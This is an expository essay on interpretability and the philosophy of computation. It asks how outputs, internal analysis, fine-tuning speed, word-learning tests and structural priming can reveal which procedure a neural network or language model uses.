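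They trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers. In many of these, they could replace the units' activity with the simple waves their theory describes, and the networks still added perfectly. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller factors, the networks tended to use circles that match those factors exactly.

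McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and the Pizza combine the two numbers in different ways. They compare this to writing a program that carries out the same search with different data structures. So the answer to which rule a network uses depends on how much detail we want. All these networks add modulo 59. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the networks all do it by combining approximate clues from several circles. Some get those clues by multiplying coordinates, and others by averaging them.

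The same choice comes up with negation. One program can count the "not"s in a phrase and check whether the total is odd, while another reverses the label each time it reads a "not". We could call these two rules, or two ways of carrying out the rule "reverse once per 'not'". People who argue over which description is right may agree about how the network works and differ only on how much detail a rule should include.

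More abstract descriptions predict less, so moving to one isn't a good way to settle every such dispute. The Pizza account predicts that the correct logit will depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, which the more abstract approximate-clues account does not. It also predicts that a disturbance will cause the most mistakes for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) makes a similar objection using a simple electronic gate that produces a high voltage only if both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes OR. Describing it as "AND or OR" is correct and avoids the choice, but Fresco and colleagues point out that this is less informative than either alternative, and that settling for it can end an investigation too soon.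 How other parts of the system use the gate's output may show which description is more useful.

The problem is less severe for a network's overall behaviour than for its internal components, because the network's text inputs and outputs already have meanings. For example, an internal unit that is active only when two other units are both active could be computing AND or OR, depending on whether activity means a feature is present or absent.

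### Can complete behaviour determine the weights?

One mathematical result seems to contradict much of this. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that for one kind of network, complete knowledge of the outputs determines the number of layers, the number of units and all the weights. Two such networks with exactly the same outputs are therefore identical, apart from trivial changes.

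The theorem applies to networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a total *x*, then outputs tanh(*x*/2), an S-shaped function. Renumbering the units within a hidden layer never changes the network's output. Neither does reversing the sign of a hidden unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights, since tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). The theorem also needs conditions to exclude special cases. For example, if two units in a layer have the same constant and incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so nobody could recover the separate weights. Almost all random choices of weights satisfy these conditions.

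Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, outline the proof. They extend the network's output from ordinary numbers to complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. For ordinary inputs tanh(*x*/2) always stays between −1 and 1, but at certain complex inputs it becomes infinite. For a unit in the first layer with one input, weight ω and constant θ, this happens at

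$$t=\frac{(2m+1)\pi i-\theta}{\omega},\qquad m=0,\pm1,\pm2,\ldots$$

These points are evenly spaced. Their spacing gives the size of ω, and their position then gives θ, with ω and θ determined up to a shared sign. The corresponding points for each later layer cluster around those of the layer before it, so a mathematician can work through the clusters to reconstruct the network one layer at a time.

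Researchers have recovered the weights of small ReLU networks from a finite number of queries. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces that meet at bends, where a unit switches on or off. Finding enough bends shows where each unit switches, which gives the ratios between its incoming weights. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Particular networks can have further ambiguities, and experiments with random weights suggest that these are more common in deeper networks.

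For the networks they cover, these results would at best let an outside observer determine the mechanism, in the sense of the weights, from behaviour. The observer would still have to work out what rule the weights implement. Anyone can download the weights of an open language model without learning how it handles "not". Zhong and colleagues had all the weights of their networks from the start, and still had to analyse them to discover the Pizza procedure.

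The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models. The proof and the search for bends both require changing the input by tiny amounts. Someone who types text into a language model can replace "good" with "fine", but can't enter a word that is 1% of the way from one to the other. The observer therefore sees the output only at separate points, and different networks can match at those points but differ in between. The addition networks, for instance, have only 3,481 possible inputs. Language models also contain components that the theorem doesn't cover, such as attention.

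### Correct parts and wrong outputs

In the cases so far, the network's outputs are correct and the question is how it produces them. But a network can also contain the right rule and still give wrong answers. For example, in some models that failed on negation, "not" moved the logits in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish two properties that do not always occur together. A network has behavioural systematicity if its outputs are right for related combinations of parts. It has representational systematicity if its internal representations are built from parts that it can recombine.

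- The test doesn't really require systematicity. The network may pass by using some shortcut, so neither success nor failure is evidence about its representations. The easy versions of SCAN are like this.
- The test does require systematicity, and the network passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that its representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues think that proving this requires looking inside. If someone found a network that passed without such representations, it would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.
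- The test requires systematicity, and the network fails. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. If the first part of a network represents a sentence correctly and a later part handles the result badly, the output will be wrong.

A 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, which Vegner and colleagues describe, illustrates the last possibility. A transformer had to make predictions that depended on several hidden variables. It did well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones, even though the researchers could read the correct variables from its activations. When they added a component that took those variables as an explicit input, the network also succeeded on new combinations.

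Reading a property from a network's activations is, by itself, weak evidence that the network uses it, because researchers can sometimes read out properties unrelated to the task. The evidence here is stronger because the network improved once the added component used the variables.

An outside observer can detect some hidden abilities. Logits may show that a network applied the correct rule even though its answer was wrong, and changing the output format may remove what prevented a correct answer, as it did for the networks tested on COGS. But if the later part of a network produces the same output whatever it receives from the earlier part, no choice of inputs will reveal what the earlier part can do.

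### Does looking inside give one answer?

Examining a network's weights and activations might identify its procedure even if its outputs can't. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

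One study used two common methods. The first looks for a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then interprets each of its units as a simple logical operation. The study found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The second method starts with a candidate procedure and looks for units that match its intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "*A* or *B*, but not both", or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". To test a match, the researchers changed the activity of the matching units and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicts. Although this causal test is demanding, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. By this test, the network used both rules, each in several places.

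As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

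Simplicity didn't pick out a single explanation here either. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or to show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. These standards could rule out many of the 45,543 explanations, most of which describe only a fragment of the network. Some networks may also compute the same thing in several ways at once, as the addition networks did with their circles, in which case it would be a mistake to expect a single explanation.

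All these networks were tiny, so the results may not carry over to language models, but nobody has shown that the problem goes away in larger networks. An investigator with access to a network's internals can run many more tests and rule out procedures that outputs alone could not. More than one procedure may still pass all of them.

### When a predictive rule is enough

Many people who study a network don't need to know which procedure it uses. For example, a company that sorts customer reviews wants to know which ones its classifier will label negative. If two rules give the same label for every review, the company can use either. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which holds that a good explanation lets us predict or control a system. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but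 make identical predictions.

Quine accepted that several grammars can fit the same language. English speakers obey any grammar that allows the right sentences, just as a falling object obeys the law of falling bodies by moving as the law describes. For someone who only wants to describe the language, choosing between equivalent grammars is a matter of convenience.

The defence is strongest when the rule predicts everything that matters to the user, which may include more than the network's current answers. Someone who plans to fine-tune the network, compress it or remove some of its units needs to know how it will behave afterwards, and two procedures with identical answers can respond differently to these changes. For example, removing circles from the Pizza network produces mistakes for particular differences between *a* and *b*. When Zhong and colleagues kept only its three main circles,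 the Pizza network got 91% of sums right, while the Clock network still got all of them right with three.

In practice, investigators also have to rely on rules they have tested on only some inputs. Knowing the network's procedure then helps even if prediction is the only goal, because it suggests where the rule might fail. For example, someone who knew that a network used the Pizza procedure to add would first test pairs on nearly opposite sides of its circles, while someone who knew only that it had added 300 random pairs correctly would have no particular reason to test one pair over another.

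## What learning something new reveals about the rule

Two systems can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when they are taught something new. A waiter who has memorised the total for every possible order will present the same bills as one who adds up the prices of the dishes. If the price of soup goes up, the first waiter has to relearn the total for every order that includes soup, while the second has to learn only one new price. No input can separate two extensionally equivalent rules, but an investigator can still teach the system something new and observe which other outputs change, or how long the learning takes.

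### Ten names and ten predicates

Philosophers first worked out this idea for people. Quine had asked what could show that one of two equivalent grammars guides a speaker. Gareth Evans answered in 1981 with a tiny language, which Wright describes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

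One theory of this language lists the meanings of its 100 sentences. Another has 21 entries: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule that a sentence is true if the predicate fits the person named. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, but Evans treated them as different claims about causes. If the first is correct, a speaker has 100 internal states, one for each sentence. If the second is correct, she has 20, one for each word. She uses two of them to understand each sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences.

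Suppose she already knows the predicates and learns a new name from a single sentence. If she builds meanings from parts, she will immediately understand the other nine sentences with that name, whereas if she relies on a list, she has to learn them one by one. Now suppose illness makes her forget *Fa*. If she relies on a list, she could forget that sentence alone, but if she builds meanings from parts, she must have lost either *a* or *F*, so she should lose nine more sentences too.

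Evans thought a full account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright objects that we would first need the evidence about learning and forgetting to decide which account of the brain to accept.

### Forgetting and revising

Martin Davies argued in 1987 that losing all the sentences that share a word isn't enough to show that a speaker was using compositional rules. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example of a speaker who stores a list of 100 sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two types of nutrient to stay alive. One type flows along the rows and the other along the columns, so a blockage in either makes her lose the meanings of all ten sentences with a particular name or predicate. She seems to have forgotten a word, even though she had only stored the meanings of whole sentences.

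Davies therefore looked at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose a speaker learns from one sentence that *a* now refers to Harry. If she has an entry for *a*, she reinterprets all ten sentences containing that name. If she has a list, even one arranged in a grid, she corrects only the meaning of that one sentence.

Revision can also distinguish the 21-entry theory from a third theory, which has 20 entries because each predicate's entry includes instructions for combining it with a name, so there is no general rule for combining words. Davies's title asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter. Suppose people start using these sentences as denials, so that *Fa* means that John is not bald. A speaker with one shared rule can change all 100 meanings by revising that rule, while a speaker with the third theory has to revise ten predicate entries.

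The table shows how many sentences each event would affect.

| What the speaker has | Learning one new name | One failure of memory | One revision about a name | One revision about combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A list in the grid | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Words and a shared rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Words, with combining built into predicates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

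The two theories built from parts differ only in the last column, so evidence that a system has an entry for each word is not enough to show that it has a single rule for combining them.

### Objections

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a trick like the nutrients couldn't work for revision too. For example, the cells in each row could be connected so that rewriting one sentence rewrites the others. But that grid would behave like a set of word entries in learning, forgetting and revision, so it is hard to say in what sense it would still be a list.

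Wright asks why we shouldn't keep the list and add a claim about causes, such as that one brain state helps the speaker understand every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the same evidence without crediting her with a rule about what *a* refers to. Wright also points out that Evans describes 20 states for a theory with 21 entries. Each word's state already disposes the speaker to combine that word correctly, so the rule for combining words is redundant. Evans also defines knowing a name partly in terms of knowing predicates, and vice versa, which Wright finds unsatisfactory as an account of the speaker's dispositions.

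Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who carries a spare heart and unknowingly experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. Each feature of the spare heart, such as its size, affects a group of predictions, and if that feature changed, those predictions would change together. On Davies's account, this person has tacit knowledge of a theory of the heart. Anyone who finds that too generous will want more than predictions that change together before attributing a theory.

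Much of this disagreement is about whether a causal structure counts as knowledge, which someone studying a network can leave open. If one change to the network alters how it handles all ten sentences containing a name, its handling of them has a shared cause, so the network isn't using a table of independent entries. The evidence doesn't show what form the shared cause takes.

### From speakers to networks

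Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no constant feature that triggers the same process each time. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that similar representations are enough, and that language models represent similar inputs in similar ways.

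Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also produced text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model stored each sentence about the tower separately, the edit would have changed only one of them. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

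That edit required access to the weights, but an outsider who can fine-tune a network could run a similar test on "not". Suppose a sentiment network scores "good" at +3 and "not good" at −3. The investigator trains it to score "good" at +1, using only examples without "not". If the network flips the score of "good", then "not good" should move to −1. If it stores "not good" as a phrase, the score should stay near −3. The investigator would also need to check "fine" and "not fine", in case the training has pulled all scores towards zero.

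### One hundred networks that compute 2*x* + 2

How quickly a trained network learns new tasks is another kind of evidence about its rule. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats that had wandered around a maze must have learned a map of it, because they were later quicker to learn a route between two points. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. It calls the pattern of speeds at which a trained network learns various new tasks its transfer profile.

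Researchers trained 100 small networks to compute 2*x* + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. Each network had one input, one output and three hidden layers of eight, four and eight ReLU units, with different random starting weights. A network could double the input and then add 2 (2·*x* + 2), or add 1 and then double the result (2·(*x* + 1)). Both procedures give the same output for every number.

The procedures differ in how many of their numbers must change to produce a new function:

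| Starting procedure | To compute 4*x* + 2 | To compute 4*x* + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·*x* + 2 | 4·*x* + 2 (one change) | 4·*x* + 4 (two changes) |
| 2·(*x* + 1) | 4·(*x* + 0.5) (two changes) | 4·(*x* + 1) (one change) |

An earlier paper, *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024), compares the numbers in a procedure to knobs that training has to turn. If fewer changes mean faster learning, a network that uses 2·*x* + 2 should learn 4*x* + 2 faster, and one that uses 2·(*x* + 1) should learn 4*x* + 4 faster, because in each case only the first 2 has to change to 4. A network that had memorised four separate answers would have to change all four for either new function, so it should learn neither faster than the other.

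Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned each network on six pairs of functions, *kx* + 2 and *kx* + *k*, with *k* equal to 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 or 20. They trained in small batches and compared the network's errors on the two functions after each batch. They counted a network as learning one function faster if its error on that function was lower after more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, excluding batches after both errors had levelled off. They attributed a procedure to a network if the results for at least five of the six pairs supported it.

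By this standard, 13 networks used 2·*x* + 2 and 54 used 2·(*x* + 1). The other 33 fitted neither. If each pair were a coin toss, the chance of attributing one procedure or the other to a network would be

$$2\times\frac{\binom{6}{5}+\binom{6}{6}}{2^{6}}=\frac{14}{64}\approx 21.9\%.$$

The probability of classifying at least 67 of 100 networks would then be below 10⁻¹³. Morrison and colleagues also added pairs with *k* = 32 and *k* = 64, and repeated the classification with each of the 28 possible sets of six pairs from the eight. The results agreed 85% of the time on average.

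The tiny probability shows that the networks' preferences were not random, but it doesn't show that they come from the procedure. The six pairs are nearly the same test with different values of *k*, so anything that makes a network quicker to learn 4*x* + 4 will probably make it quicker to learn 8*x* + 8.

The results count against the simple alternative that closeness to the original function alone determined learning speed. Each *kx* + 2 is slightly closer to that function than its partner, because it has the same constant, so under this alternative every network should have learned *kx* + 2 faster. Most of the networks that Morrison and colleagues could classify learned the partner faster, so something about the individual networks must have mattered.

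### Looking for the difference in other ways

Morrison and colleagues tried to find the same two groups without fine-tuning. Accuracy didn't distinguish them, whether measured on the original inputs or on inputs from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600. A classifier that used accuracy to predict the groups always predicted 2·(*x* + 1), the most common classification.

They then examined the networks' activations and weights. Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which inputs produce similar activations. On five versions of this measure, networks in the same group were no more alike than networks in different groups. Weights were slightly more alike within groups, but not enough to classify the networks reliably. A program trained directly on the weights of 80 networks classified at most 65% of the other 20 correctly, over 100 ways of dividing the networks.

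Decoding, which tries to read a particular quantity from a network's activations, could have been the most direct test, but it couldn't show whether the networks doubled or added first. A network that doubles first should contain 2*x* at some point, and one that adds first should contain *x* + 1. Morrison and colleagues could read both quantities perfectly from every hidden layer, because anyone who can read *x* from the activations can work out 2*x* and *x* + 1, whichever of them the network uses.

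The same team ran two larger experiments with networks that classify images. The first used 100,000 pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules, divided into two groups of two shapes. The correct label was 1 if

$$\text{shape}\times(\text{object colour}+\text{background}+\text{area})>0,$$

and 0 otherwise, where "shape" was −1 for one group and 1 for the other. A network might detect the two shapes in a group jointly, without distinguishing them, or have a separate detector for each. With separate detectors, it should quickly learn labels that divide the shapes into new groups. With joint detectors, it should find that harder than labels that keep the groups but reverse the effect of, say, the background.

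Morrison and colleagues attributed joint detectors to 29 of 60 networks and separate detectors to 24. In the second experiment, which used three-dimensional shapes and a more complicated formula, the numbers were 20 and 36. Again, they could not reliably distinguish the groups by accuracy or by analysing activations and weights. The conference poster *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that could detect an ellipse's area and circularity either separately or jointly.

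### The procedure, or the ease of changing the weights?

If nothing inside the networks matches the two groups, it is unclear what learning speed measures. Morrison and colleagues present this as a dilemma. If internal analysis is the best guide to a network's procedure, there is currently no independent reason to believe their classifications, although better analyses might confirm them. Otherwise, we could say that a network's transfer profile makes it true that the network uses a certain procedure, even if none of its parts correspond to the procedure's steps. Morrison's earlier paper defends this second view, and accepts that the procedure then depends on the training data and learning rule as well as on the network.

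Morrison and colleagues illustrated this with a hand-built network simple enough for anyone to see that it multiplies the input by 2 and adds 2. With ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, the network learned 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, as expected. When they used a learning rule that also penalised differences between the weights, it learned 4*x* + 4 faster, presumably because both weights could rise to 4 together. Judged by learning speed, the same network with the same weights had switched from 2*x* + 2 to 2·(*x* + 1).

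Even with an ordinary learning rule, what a network learns next may not reveal the order of its operations. For example, a network might have a single hidden unit that passes on its total unchanged. It multiplies *x* by an input weight of 1, adds a constant of 1 and multiplies the result by an output weight of 2, so it adds first and doubles second. Raising the output weight to 4 would give 4*x* + 4, while raising the input weight to 2 instead would give 2·(2*x* + 1), which is 4*x* + 2. The network can therefore reach either function by changing one weight.

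Gradient descent adjusts both weights together. For inputs between −50 and 50, the error in the slope is far larger than the error in the constant, so training corrects the slope first. With small steps, the slope reaches 4 when the input weight is about 1.7 and the output weight about 2.4, while the constant inside the unit has hardly changed. The network then computes roughly 4*x* + 2.4, which is closer to 4*x* + 2 than to 4*x* + 4, so the learning-speed test would favour the wrong procedure, 2·*x* + 2.

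Learning speed therefore depends on both the procedure and which weights training moves most easily, and the test alone can't separate the two. The classifications of the 100 networks may still be correct. Researchers could check the method on networks whose procedures they have already identified by examining their internals, such as those that add using the Clock or Pizza algorithm. They could also repeat the fine-tuning with several learning rules, because a classification that changes with the learning rule doesn't depend on the original network alone.

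The method is black-box only if that term allows the observer to train the network. The observer needs to start many training runs from the same network and track its errors closely. The experiment with 100 networks took 12 fine-tuning runs per network, or 1,200 in all. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service may also have little control over the learning rule, which matters a great deal to this method. Morrison and colleagues add that the method might need too much training data to be practical for the largest language models, and that it can't be used on a system that no longer learns.

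### Teaching language models new words

With language models, investigators can test what else a model learns from new examples, rather than how fast it learns them. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences with invented words into the 16 million words of Wikipedia text used to train a small model. They then tested whether the model gave a higher score to "wug has devoted herself" than to "wug has devoted himself".

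Some models trained on the correct test sentence itself, some on a sentence with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself", and some only on a sentence with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work". Each sentence appeared up to 100 times. A learner with an entry for "wug" that includes its gender should benefit from all three kinds of sentence.

Training on the test sentence itself generally worked. Training on other sentences with the same structure also helped, though more slowly, in four of the seven areas of grammar that Oba and colleagues tested. In the other three, including the gender of "herself", the models didn't learn what they needed from such sentences even after many repetitions. In those areas, they came closer to memorizing individual sentences than to learning a word they could use in new ones.

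Sentences with a different structure rarely helped and sometimes did harm. In "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", the object of the new verb "wug" is "what", which comes before it. The more often models saw such sentences, the less they favoured "some trees wugged the car" over "some trees wugged". They seem to have learned a rule about word order, that nothing comes after "wug", rather than that the verb takes an object.

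These models were tiny by today's standards, so the results show how such a test works more than what current models can do. The choice of invented word also mattered. Oba and colleagues used artificial tags without endings, so that the inserted sentences were the only clue. When they added a plural "s" where it belonged, the model chose correctly between "this" and "these" 80.5% of the time before it had seen the word, compared with 47% without the "s".

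Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small transformers learn a more abstract kind of generalisation, called an overhypothesis. Children learn that balls are round, but also that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. The second generalisation is an overhypothesis, and it leads them to expect that objects named by a new noun will share a shape too. Cacioli trained the transformers on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The word for shape, "mundi", was the same for every blicket, while the words for colour and texture varied. The training text covered 32 nouns, each with its own fixed shape.

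The models chose correctly between two shape words 100% of the time for familiar nouns and about 51% of the time for new nouns, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that they had memorised examples without forming the overhypothesis.

The first result is weaker than it looks. When Cacioli checked which word the models ranked highest among all words, only those from one of the five random seeds ever gave the correct shape, and they did so for 66% of familiar nouns. The second result can't support the conclusion, because the models had seen no example of the new nouns. Even a learner who knows that all zulls have the same shape can't tell which shape without seeing one, so any learner would have scored 50%.

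In another, more informative test by Cacioli, some training texts gave one set of nouns a fixed shape and another set a fixed texture. For the texture set, the models chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time when the surrounding sentence pattern indicated the noun's set, but 14% to 24% of the time when they had only the noun. They apparently relied on the sentence pattern rather than on what they had learned about each noun. Cacioli notes that the very repetitive training text may have encouraged this.

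### Structural priming

A single sentence can influence a language model without any change to its weights. English speakers can say "The girl gave the boy a book" or "The girl gave a book to the boy". Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people who have just used one of these structures are more likely to use it again, even to describe something unrelated. This effect, called structural priming, suggests that the earlier and later sentences share something in the speaker's mind besides their words.

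An observer with access to string probabilities can look for the same effect in a language model. If *t* is a target sentence such as "The chef handed the waiter a plate", the size of the effect is

$$\log P(t\mid \text{same structure})-\log P(t\mid \text{other structure}).$$

The first term uses the probability of *t* after "The girl gave the boy a book", and the second uses its probability after "The girl gave a book to the boy". A positive result means the matching structure made the target more likely. The test needs only two queries and doesn't require permission to train the network.

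It is hard to tell what the model has carried over. Two sentences with the same structure often share small words such as "to", or have similar lengths. They also have the same order of nouns and verbs, which a model could pick up without representing who gives and who receives. "The girl drove a car to the lake" helps to separate these explanations because it has the same word order as "The girl gave a book to the boy" but no recipient. If both sentences raise the probability of "The chef handed a plate to the waiter" by the same amount, the effect probably comes from word order.

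Cacioli's study shows why such controls matter in tests of whether a model has learned a new word. Before asking about the new noun "zull", Cacioli gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is best. The same example helped almost as much when the question was about a different new noun, giving an average rank of 4.33, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from learning what zulls are. Cacioli attributes it to priming by the sentence pattern, though repeating the word "sallo" may also have contributed.

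Even this doesn't show whether the models had formed the overhypothesis. Cacioli found that they represented all the new nouns almost identically, because training had never adjusted the numbers that stand for those words. A model that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun will treat them alike, whatever it has learned about nouns in general. A fairer test would first train the models briefly on a few sentences about zulls that don't mention shape, so that the word has its own representation, and then give the example.
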